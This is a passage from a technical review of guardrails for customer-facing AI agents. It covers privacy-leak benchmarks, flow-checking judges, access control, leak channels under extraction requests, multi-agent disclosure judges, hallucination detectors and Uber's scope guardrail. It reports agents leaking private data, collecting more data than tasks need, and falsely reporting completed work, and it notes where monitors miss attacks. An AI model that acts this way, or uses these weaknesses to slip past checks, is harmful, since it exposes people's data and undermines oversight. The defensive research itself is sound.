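Privacy instructions reduced leaks to 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude, but raised Claude's omissions to 16.5%. These leak rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which models had already leaked. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the judges, so GPT-5.5's lead deserves some caution.

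Newer models still overshare. *AgentCIScope* (2026) includes instructions designed to encourage unnecessary disclosure. It found leaks in 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. The same model's rate could differ by more than ten percentage points between frameworks. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 points, so an agent that passes a privacy test once may fail it on the next run.

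*PrivacyFlow* (2026) tests agents over longer use, with 5,873 tasks arranged in 986 sequences. The user's mail, calendar and notes change over time within these sequences. An agent passes a task if it completes it without an improper disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every task in about 21% of the sequences.

### A judge that examines each flow

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model correctly identified information as sensitive 98% of the time when asked directly, but still leaked private details in 33.1% of the tasks. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about completing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

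Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that makes the model judge explicitly what it may share. The model lists each flow of information that the task implies and states its five parameters. It then answers yes or no on whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and leaves the rejected information out of its final message or makes it less specific. For the hotel's reply, it should list sharing the other guest's number as a flow to a stranger and reject it.

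Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on 493 tasks from PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark, and compared it with a general instruction to be discreet.

| Model | Leaks, general instruction | Leaks, PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness out of 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58, 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69, 2.45 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69, 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68, 2.65 |

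Of the eight models in this test, only DeepSeek-R1 achieved the reduction in leaks of over 75% that the paper claims across diverse models. Qwen3-8B's leaks fell by 39%. Every model also became slightly less helpful.

DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 tasks. In 18 of them it found the flow but wrongly judged it appropriate, and in three it missed the flow. In another 11 it correctly rejected the flow but still included the information in the message. A separate guardrail could prevent most of those 11 leaks, because ordinary code can hold back a message that contains a rejected item. The guardrail can't do much about the 18 wrong judgements.

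Wang and colleagues also built a version closer to a guardrail, a separate tool that reads the drafted email and the trajectory before the agent sends anything. On 150 tasks with working Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut the leak rate of agents running on OpenAI's o3 from 26.3% to 5.3%. The agent has to call the tool itself, so it would be safer for the harness to run the check on every outgoing email. On 36 more complicated tasks, which involved three tools and a second agent, a version of PrivacyChecker in the agent's instructions reduced the leak rate only from 28.6% to 16.7%. These models are all old now, and current ones may judge information flows better.

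### Training a model to disclose less

Developers can also train the agent to share only what the task needs, which leaves fewer leaks for the guardrail to catch.

Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. They had 599 people compare pairs of responses to 1,350 scenarios, mark leaks and omissions, and explain their choices. During training, the model writes four responses to a scenario. A judge compares every pair on a scale from −2 to +2, and if s(i, j) is its preference for response i over response j, then

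reward(i) = [sum of s(i, j) over the other three responses] / 3

If the judge prefers a response to three others by margins of 2, 1 and 0, that response earns a reward of 1. Very short responses lose up to 4 points, which stops the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing. As in FaithJudge, the judge sees human annotations of other responses to the same scenario.

The table compares this reward with two others for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model. String matching rewards responses for including required words and avoiding forbidden ones. The learned reward comes from a second model that was trained on the human labels and doesn't see the annotations for the scenario it is scoring. The figures are percentages.

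| Training | Leaked | Omitted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| String matching | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Learned reward | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| Judge with annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

String matching and the learned reward reduced leaks partly by teaching the model to withhold information the user needed. The judge with annotations halved the leaks without causing this problem. But the trained model still had far fewer faultless responses than GPT-5.5 without this training, so a hotel that can use a stronger model would gain more from switching than from training a weaker one.

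The model behind the learned reward is also a fine-tuned leak detector. Its agreement with the human leak labels rose from 48.5% before training to 82.1% after. People marked about 58% of the training responses as leaks, so always answering "leak" would probably score near that.

Training the agent requires access to its weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. *PrivAct* (2026), which presents a related method, notes this limitation for closed models. Other training can undo the benefit. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be a more helpful assistant made it worse at deciding what it may share, even though the training data consisted of harmless office tasks. A hotel that fine-tunes its agent on friendly conversations should repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

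### Permissions, consent and the origin of each item

A guardrail can look up what the hotel has already decided instead of asking a model what seems appropriate. This requires data on which record each detail came from, whom that record is about and who may receive it. Consent records would show that Anna Berg agreed to share her number with the taxi firm, and the written policy would cover requests from the police.

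Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, built such a check for a simulated clinic. It is ordinary code that sits between the agent and the documents and decides before the agent reads anything:

permit = (the requester's role is valid in this setting) AND (the document's list of permitted roles includes that role) AND (the document is not about an individual OR the requester is assigned to its subject)

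A nurse can therefore open a patient's chart only if nurses may read that kind of document and the clinic has assigned her to that patient. The code doesn't use the wording of the request, so rephrasing it can't change the decision.

The code decided all 2,520 possible requests, one for each pairing of 24 people with 105 documents, as the policy required, which shows only that the code works. The more informative experiment replaced the human labels on the documents with labels written by language models.

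| Labels written by | Sensitivity level correct | Permitted roles correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |

The models were fairly good at describing how sensitive a document was and much worse at listing who should receive it. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's text doesn't contain that decision. One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs. A hotel could let a model suggest how sensitive each document is, but a member of staff should set the list of recipients.

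Checking the origin of information in a finished reply is harder, because the agent rewrites what it reads. Code can match a phone number to a booking, but not the word "Yes". One cautious solution is to give the reply the restrictions of everything the agent has read:

permitted recipients of the reply = the people permitted to receive every item the agent read

If the agent has read the public cancellation policy and Anna Berg's booking, the reply may go to her or to staff. If the agent has also read another guest's booking, only staff may receive the reply, even if it just states the cancellation deadline. This rule catches paraphrases and one-word leaks, but it blocks many harmless replies unless the agent reads little beyond what it needs.

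### Shared stores and memory

Many hotels would put all their bookings in one searchable store. A similarity search finds the records that best match a question, regardless of who asked it, so a guest's question about a late arrival may bring up another guest's booking. The same can happen if an agent saves its notes from every conversation in one place.

The simplest protection is to filter records by guest before searching, so that the agent receives only those the current guest may see. This protects better than an output check because the agent can't leak a record it never received. An output check must recognise leaked data in any form and cover every channel through which the agent could send it. Filtering also prevents needless access. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that agents often collect more private data than a task requires, which a check of the reply alone would not detect.

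Filtering also has limits. Thornton and colleagues assume that another system has already verified who is asking, and they exclude information left over from earlier in the conversation. If the harness reuses one guest's session for the next, the filter won't remove the first guest's information, as may have happened when Kimi showed one user another's CV. Some agents also need data that they mustn't repeat. The hotel's agent has to read Anna Berg's number to book her taxi, and only a check on its output can stop it from giving that number to someone else. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists access control among the input-side defences and data sanitisation among the output-side ones.

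Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests testing these boundaries with invented records. A tester puts a marker in a private document, asks questions likely to retrieve it, and checks that the marker never appears in an answer, link or tool call outside its permitted scope. The tester can also place records just outside the folder the user assigned to the agent. The agent should ask before opening them, even if the user may open them, because the task doesn't cover them. Kota recommends rerunning such tests whenever the model, the search index or the permissions change.

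### How much leaks through each outlet

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured how private data gets from an agent's internal sources to places where an outsider can see it. They traced the data through the same four stages each time: the agent selects private items, adds them to the model's input, runs the task and produces something visible.

The tests used four purpose-built systems. Two were agents with memory, one for medical records and one for web tasks. Each stored 200 records and retrieved three or four per request. The third answered questions from a store of five documents, retrieving two at a time. The fourth used tools, and private items could appear in the arguments of a tool call or in a tool result repeated to the user.

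Let U be the set of private items that the agent selected for a request and V the set that an outsider could recover from the outlet. The two main measures are

any leak = share of requests for which V is not empty

complete leak = share of requests for which V contains all of U

Each system was tested with five models, and received the same 30 requests in each of five runs per model. The table shows the percentage with any leak, followed by the percentage with a complete leak.

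| Outlet | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen3.5-plus | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions based on memory | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 95 / 21 | 98 / 20 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Tool-call arguments | 28 / 26 | 27 / 27 | 31 / 31 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 49 |
| Repeated tool results | 37 / 36 | 37 / 37 | 40 / 40 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

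People sometimes try to extract private data from agents, and these rates come from requests written to do that. When Huang and colleagues removed the extraction wording from the requests to the tool system, leak rates fell to 0–2.7% for arguments and 0–6.7% for repeated results. The table therefore shows what each outlet can reveal when someone tries to extract data, not how often it leaks in normal work.

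In the memory tests, every model revealed 55 distinct records from the medical agent and 57 from the web agent, with no variation between runs. Results this uniform probably reflect the design of those two systems rather than the models. In the tool tests, the choice of model made a large difference, so a hotel that switches models should retest its tool calls as well as its replies.

With four documents retrieved per request instead of two, MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something every time, but its rate of complete leaks fell from 21% to 6%. A partial leak still exposes any guest whose details it includes.

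Huang and colleagues then read 200 of the outputs to see what exact matching had missed. They found leaks in 100, of which matching had caught 88. The other 12 revealed private information in different words. The study doesn't cover logs or screens used by human reviewers, and its document and tool systems are much simpler than real ones.

### Harmless details that add up

Suppose the hotel has 200 guests, of whom one in ten is Swedish and one in twenty is attending a dental conference. If the agent mentions that a guest who complained about noise is Swedish, 20 people fit. If it also mentions the conference, and the two facts are independent, the expected number is

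200 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1

Neither detail identifies anyone, but together they probably do. To catch this, a guardrail has to remember what each recipient already knows.

Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, built a prompted judge that does so for teams of agents. It also looks ahead to where the information will go next. An item may leave memory only if every planned transfer is appropriate:

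release = appropriate(transfer 1, given what recipient 1 has) AND appropriate(transfer 2, given what recipient 2 has) AND …

If one transfer is not allowed, the strict version withholds the item from the start. A more flexible version shares the item up to that transfer and removes it from later messages.

They tested the judge on 144 cases with four agents each, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The table shows the average number of improper disclosures and the share of task questions the agents answered correctly.

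| What the judge examines | Improper disclosures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Release to the first recipient, with its history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| All planned transfers, flexible version | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| All planned transfers, strict version | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead removed most of the disclosures and reduced accuracy only slightly. Every case included one or two compromised agents, which probably raised the disclosure counts. When Haiku was also the judge, the strict version reduced correct answers from 81.0% to 62.2%, so the method depends heavily on the judge. It also requires a fixed plan of which agent will contact which, and many agents change their plans as they work.

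No guardrail can record everything a recipient knows. Nissenbaum retells an example by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted to murder. Another man then greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. A guardrail checking the priest's remark would have had no record of what the other man was about to say.

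Sensitive facts can also be inferred from a single kind of data, as when the US retailer Target used customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that a company may treat such a conclusion as freely as the purchase data behind it, and suggests that the stricter norms for information about pregnancy might also apply to the purchases. A request to the hotel for halal meals or a fridge for insulin deserves the same protection as information about the guest's religion or health.

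There is still little research on this problem. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found that leaks from combined details and from inference across a session were the least-covered risks. The only mechanism it found that addresses both is information-flow control, which tracks restrictions on data as it moves through a system. This is similar to the cautious rule for replies above.

### When people disagree about the norms

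All of these checks need a norm to apply, and people don't always agree on one. When two of Tamber and colleagues' annotators judged whether the same response leaked information, they agreed 78.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.56. Pairs of language-model judges had an average kappa of 0.47. Showing the judges human annotations of other responses to the same scenario raised this to 0.71. The hotel could similarly give its judge a few past cases with the staff's decisions and reasons.

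Judges can agree on a norm that is wrong. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, then tests them against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality passes partly because patients who fear disclosure may avoid doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. She also concedes that some norms may have survived only because they suit powerful people.

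Applying legal rules also takes judgement. Thornton and colleagues asked models to judge 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts on 87.8% of the disclosures but approved 11 of the 20 that the law prohibited.

The hotel will find no court ruling on some of its hardest cases. For example, a mother may ask whether her 17-year-old son has checked in, and a father he is trying to avoid may ask the same thing. The hotel's managers should decide in advance what the agent should tell such parents.

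## Accuracy and robustness in side-by-side tests

On RAGTruth, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 85.1% as a prompted judge, and the fine-tuned HalluGuard reached 84.0%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Tamber and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whole summaries, while Bergeron and colleagues gave HalluGuard separate claims. Choosing between the two approaches requires a test that gives both the same inputs.

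### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Every checker should judge the same outputs and receive the same evidence, unless the test is about evidence. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares a method that works from the question alone with MiniCheck, which also received a reference text. MiniCheck did better, with a ROC AUC of 0.987 on the full question set, but the paper notes that the two had different information.

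The labels need to be the same too, and reliable enough to measure the differences being tested. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had two language models re-examine 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems. Both models attributed 38% of these to a wrong or debatable label. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat gaps of less than about five points as possible noise, though the small sample makes this a rough guide.

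A detection threshold set where hallucinations are common can perform poorly where they are rare. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, and 2.5% of the answers to commonsense questions were. Thresholds set where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense answers, compared with about 0.05 for flagging every answer.

Finally, the models should be of similar age, because a test of a 2024 judge against a 2026 detector also measures two years of general progress.

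### Errors written to order and errors that arise naturally

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) comes fairly close to this standard. Its dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from source texts, which average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any sentence was unsupported or contradicted. About 35% of the answers were hallucinated, partly because the team selected questions where a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer.

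The prompted judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested with three prompts: a plain prompt, the plain prompt plus three examples the judge had previously got wrong, and a prompt rewritten by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. SelfCheckGPT compared each answer with three new ones. The fine-tuned detector was Mistral 7B, trained separately on each dataset's examples.

HaluEval, one of the four datasets, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was asked to write. The errors in the other three datasets arose naturally. The table gives F1 scores.

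| Checker | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |

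The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, probably because it had learned how GPT-3.5 writes when instructed to give wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. A hotel's agent that invents a refund does so without being instructed to, so the HaluEval score is a poor guide to how well a detector would catch that error.

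The judge's fall from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth has a different explanation. F1 depends on how common faults are. If π is the share of faulty outputs, r the recall and a the false alarm rate,

F1 = 2πr / [π(1 + r) + (1 − π)a]

Half of HaluEval's answers are faulty, but the published scores imply that only about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers are. On HaluEval, the judge had a recall of 0.872 and a false alarm rate of about 0.24. If 18% of answers were faulty, those rates would give an F1 of 0.59, slightly below the judge's score on RAGTruth. Its balanced accuracy was 81.5% on HaluEval and 82.5% on RAGTruth, so it handled RAGTruth's natural errors just as well. It did worse on TRIVIA+, at 76.6%. The fine-tuned detector's balanced accuracy fell from 99.6% on HaluEval to roughly 81% on RAGTruth and 74% on TRIVIA+.

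On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned detector had the higher F1, but the judge had slightly higher balanced accuracy. The judge caught 86% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound answers, while the detector caught 70% and wrongly flagged 9%. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for the detector and SelfCheckGPT using the test answers, so those two F1 scores are somewhat optimistic. The judges answered yes or no, so they had no threshold to tune.

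SelfCheckGPT was the least stable. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it nearly matched the judge on TRIVIA+, but on RAGTruth only 21% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 there was 0.346, barely above the 0.31 that a checker would get by flagging every answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B are both old, so these results aren't a basis for ranking current judges against current detectors. They also don't show how much access to evidence helps, because every checker either had the source or judged answers that a model had written from one.

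### Long sources and noisy labels

All the checkers in the table did worse on TRIVIA+ when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. The table gives F1 for three of them.

| Checker | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

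Chen and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline for every detector, but hallucinations were also rarer with long sources (27.8% of answers, against 40.0% with short ones). If the test answers had similar shares, the formula above predicts a fall of about 0.09 for the judge even if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. That would account for all of the judge's actual fall but less than half of the fine-tuned detector's. The fine-tuned detector was trained on few long sources, because the team had removed the longest 16% of its training examples. ReDeEP, a detector that reads a model's internal states, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers.

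The study also tested how wrong labels affect the scores. A language model relabelled the answers, and its labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. The judge with three examples scored 0.929 against the model's labels, compared with 0.692 against the human ones. The relabelling model had the same basic prompt as the judges, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered the judge's score to 0.613. A hotel that grades its guardrail against another language model's labels could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

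Wrong labels in the training data did less damage. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of noise. With 645 test answers, some of this drop may be due to chance. The judge given examples hardly changed, since it uses only three.

### The same checker with different evidence

To measure how much evidence helps, a test must use the same checker throughout and vary only the evidence it receives. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, with six language models and 1,738 Japanese claims. The claims came from language models' answers to questions about misleading social media posts, and people had labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

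Each model judged the claims with no evidence, with the passage people used to label them, with a longer extract from the same page, and with extracts from up to ten pages. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models, averaged over the three labels. Random guessing scores 0.313.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | One page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
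| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

Giving the models the deciding passage raised their scores by 15 to 27 points. With it, even Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small open model, did better than Sonnet 5 did without evidence. But Llama-3.1-Swallow lost nearly all of this gain when it had to find the passage among several pages, while the two commercial models lost little more than they did when reading one full page. A hotel could probably use a small checker if its search is good, but it needs a stronger model if its search is poor.

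These gains somewhat overstate the value of evidence. About a third of the claims are labeled "not enough information". That label depends on the pages the annotators saw, so a model without those pages can only guess when to use it. The test also ensured that the extracts included the deciding passage, which no live search can guarantee.

Adding the original question and the full answer hurt the four open models badly. When given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 called 93% of claims supported, up from 54%, even though it was told to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. The two commercial models were much less affected. A guardrail that uses a small model should therefore include only as much of the answer as is needed to understand the claim.

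Niwa and colleagues also separated claims that directly answer the question from side details. All six models were less accurate on the direct answers, although the difference was statistically clear for only three. Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the side details. For the hotel, correct verdicts on less important details could raise the average score and obscure mistakes about the refund.

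Poor evidence can make a model less accurate at checking claims than no evidence. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with and without evidence. On 63 claims from the open web, it judged 81.0% correctly with no evidence, 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search and 87.3% with passages that people had chosen. On 55 climate claims from social media, the figures were 69.1%, 60.0% and 70.9%. Some of the fall may be reasonable caution, because a model that finds its passages irrelevant may answer "not enough evidence", which counts as an error if the claim is false. The samples are small, but the drop from 81.0% to 38.1% is too large to be due to chance. It also fits OpenAI's finding that its check became less accurate as irrelevant documents filled the store.

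Better searches usually help, especially with recent facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search made models 27.0 to 42.1 points more accurate at checking claims about facts that had changed. In *CommunityFact* (2026), whose claims postdate the models' training, every model without search scored below the weakest model with search. But in *CaseFacts* (2026), one model judged claims about US Supreme Court decisions less accurately with open web search (57.4%) than from memory (60.0%). Training data probably covers the court's older rulings well, but probably not a hotel's cancellation policy.

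### Telling the judge what the agent is for

Uber has compared several ways to build a guardrail for its customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, which checks every request and reply against a written description of the agent's job. For example, it should stop a ride-booking agent from giving medical advice, even if the advice is correct.

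The team considered four designs:

- comparing a message with stored examples of permitted and forbidden messages
- a classifier fine-tuned on such examples
- a language model that reads the description of the agent's job
- a hybrid that compares messages with the stored examples first and sends unclear cases to a language model

Pal and colleagues rated four designs on accuracy and on performance with new agents. On both, they rated the language model alone and the hybrid "high", the fine-tuned classifier "medium" and the comparison with examples "low". These ratings are only qualitative, since they published no scores. The fine-tuned classifier did well on agents in its training data but got worse on new ones, or when an agent's job changed, because the boundary it had learned was out of date. It then needed retraining, whereas with a language model an engineer can edit the description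 instead. Uber chose the language model alone because the hybrid was harder to maintain.

They do give figures for the choice of model. The table shows the percentage of messages each model approved and its median response time.

| Model | Legitimate requests, random sample | Out-of-scope requests | Attacks | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96 | 1 | 7 | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99 | 5 | 15 | 95 ms |
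| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 0 | 7 | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 0.5 | 12 | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67 | 5 | 11 | 81 ms |

Uber picked Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The model blocked the fewest legitimate requests and met Uber's latency target, but it let through more attacks than any other model tested, so a bank might choose a different one.

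Pal and colleagues built PAGE to measure the effect of the description. The benchmark contains 2,180 requests and replies for four invented agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. They used the same model throughout and changed only its input. The results below are percentages and cover 2,000 messages.

| What the judge received | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Sound messages blocked |
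|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7 | 57.3 | 92.6 | 3.7 |
| List of permitted behaviour | 93.2 | 83.3 | 96.8 | 3.7 |
| Refined list of permitted behaviour | 95.9 | 93.5 | 97.0 | 3.6 |
| List of forbidden behaviour | 71.2 | 14.5 | 87.2 | 8.7 |
| Refined permitted list and forbidden list | 94.9 | 96.8 | 99.2 | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement came from harmless requests that belonged to a different agent, such as asking the banking agent to book a flight. A list of forbidden behaviour can't cover all of these. Adding the forbidden list to the refined permitted list caught a few more bad messages but more than doubled the share of acceptable messages blocked.

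The team refined the list by studying the judge's errors on PAGE, so the 95.9% could partly reflect fitting the list to the test. To check this, they revised the list using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, where accuracy was 96.0%. That is reassuring, but about 17% of the main set's messages duplicate others, so some may have appeared in both halves. A more serious concern is that the benchmark's labels are based on the same permitted lists that the guardrail uses. This favours the lists over a general description, and the test can't detect errors in the lists.

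PAGE also measures scope violations, with no separate score for hallucinations or leaks. A hotel agent that invents a refund is still within scope, because talking about refunds is its job. Some of the behaviour forbidden in PAGE would be a leak, such as forwarding private Slack messages, but a high overall score doesn't show that a guardrail would detect a leak of another guest's phone number.

In Uber's tests, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of deliberate attempts to get past it, even in the worst case.

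### New tasks and subjects

Uber's experience with the fine-tuned classifier is fairly typical. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, tested FlowJudge and GLIDER, two small models fine-tuned to apply any scoring guide the user writes. Their F1 scores were 0.09 and 0.38 on the unfamiliar task of recognising faulty tool calls. Three worked examples raised FlowJudge's score to 0.50, but its verdicts then agreed poorly between runs, with a kappa of only about 0.26. It also marked down one correct call despite finding that the call met all the criteria.

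Detectors that read a model's internal states can also fail on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly, where it did no better than chance. Both datasets contain answers based on sources, so even a modest change in the data can matter. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in other detectors, and got better results across subjects by continuing the conversation after an answer and measuring how sharply the model's uncertainty changed.

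Systems that search for evidence have trouble with new subjects too. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest, scored an F1 of 0.70 on scientific claims but 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The best system on the climate claims, a small model trained on other claims from the same dataset, scored 0.61 without seeing any evidence. It had presumably learned which wording tends to go with which label. A hotel should be suspicious of a detector that does equally well without the documents.

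Prompted models adapt more easily, but examples in the prompt can make them less accurate on data unlike those examples. In *ReCoPII* (2026), adding three examples from a dataset of personal details to the prompt improved three models on that dataset but made all of them worse on another. GPT-4o-mini's F1 on the second dataset fell from 61% to 51%.

Fine-tuning on the right data can make a small model very good at detecting personal data. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) fine-tuned an 8B model on accident reports and raised its precision from 0.41 to 0.91, higher than that of a prompted 27B model. *CAPID* reports a similar gain on user questions, with F1 rising from 0.48 to 0.96. An older model overtook Privacy Filter in three languages with 100 labelled examples, but Uppala found that other synthetic personal data could take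 up to 500 and medical text about 1,000. Several hundred reviewed replies may therefore be enough for the hotel to train its own detector, as long as its agent's work stays much the same.

### New languages

A detector that works in English may be almost useless in another language. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models for facts such as capital cities, in five languages. They trained small classifiers to recognise wrong answers from the models' internal signals. The table gives ROC AUC in per cent for the questions about capitals, averaged over the four models. The last column is approximate.

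| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on all five | Trained on English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Hindi | 70 | 68 | 54 |
| Bengali | 71 | 71 | 56 |
| Urdu | 70 | 67 | 52 |

The English-only classifier did barely better than guessing on Urdu. With training examples in the language being tested, detection varied far less across languages than the models' own knowledge did. On the same questions, the share of correct answers was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, while the ROC AUC of a similar classifier was only 6% lower. The test used short answers with a single correct fact, so the results may not carry over to long replies.

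Training on many languages looks like a sensible default. In *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), small models trained on all the available languages usually detected hallucinated passages better than models trained only on the target language. They also did better than prompted models. But multilingual training can't fully make up for an agent's own weakness in a language. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which reads internal states, scored 98.4% on HaluEval in English, 96.2% in French and 78.5% in Amharic with the same underlying model. HaluEval's errors were generated by a model on request and are relatively easy to detect, so natural errors in Amharic would probably be harder to detect.

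For personal data, closely related languages cause less trouble. *PRvL* (2025) tested a fine-tuned DeepSeek model on separate Spanish and Italian texts, and it found 94% of the personal data in the Spanish texts and 99% in the Italian ones. An older name-recognition model also found most of the personal data, but well over half of what it flagged was harmless.

### The approaches by fault

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. Only the three rows on personal data share a test, so only their scores are directly comparable. "No direct evidence" means none of the studies covered here measured that point.

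| Fault | Approach | Accuracy | Transfer to new material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Prompted judge with the source | F1 0.694 on TRIVIA+ | Similar balanced accuracy on HaluEval and RAGTruth, lower on TRIVIA+ | Verdicts depend on how the prompt defines a fault |
| Unsupported claims | Fine-tuned detector with the source | F1 0.663 on TRIVIA+ | HalluGuard averaged 75.7% balanced accuracy on 11 datasets | Can learn the style of its training errors |
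| Unsupported claims | Comparing repeated answers | F1 0.675 on TRIVIA+, 0.346 on RAGTruth | Unstable between datasets | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| False short answers | Classifier that reads internal signals | ROC AUC about 0.80 in English | 0.52 to 0.62 from English to four other languages | Needs access to the model's internals |
| False reports of completed work | Prompted judge with session records | F1 0.931 on coding reports | No direct evidence | Records may be incomplete |
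| Personal data | Patterns and name recognition (Presidio) | F1 0.20 in 25 languages | Better on structured data than on names | Ignores most of the context |
| Personal data | Fine-tuned detector (Privacy Filter) | F1 0.51 in the same test | Very poor on names in Farsi and Ukrainian | Has no record of whose data it is |
| Personal data | Prompted judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | F1 0.64 in the same test | Prompted models led in all 25 languages | May repeat the data it finds |
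| Improper disclosure | Prompted check of each information flow | Cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% | Smaller reduction on more complicated tasks | Approves some improper flows |
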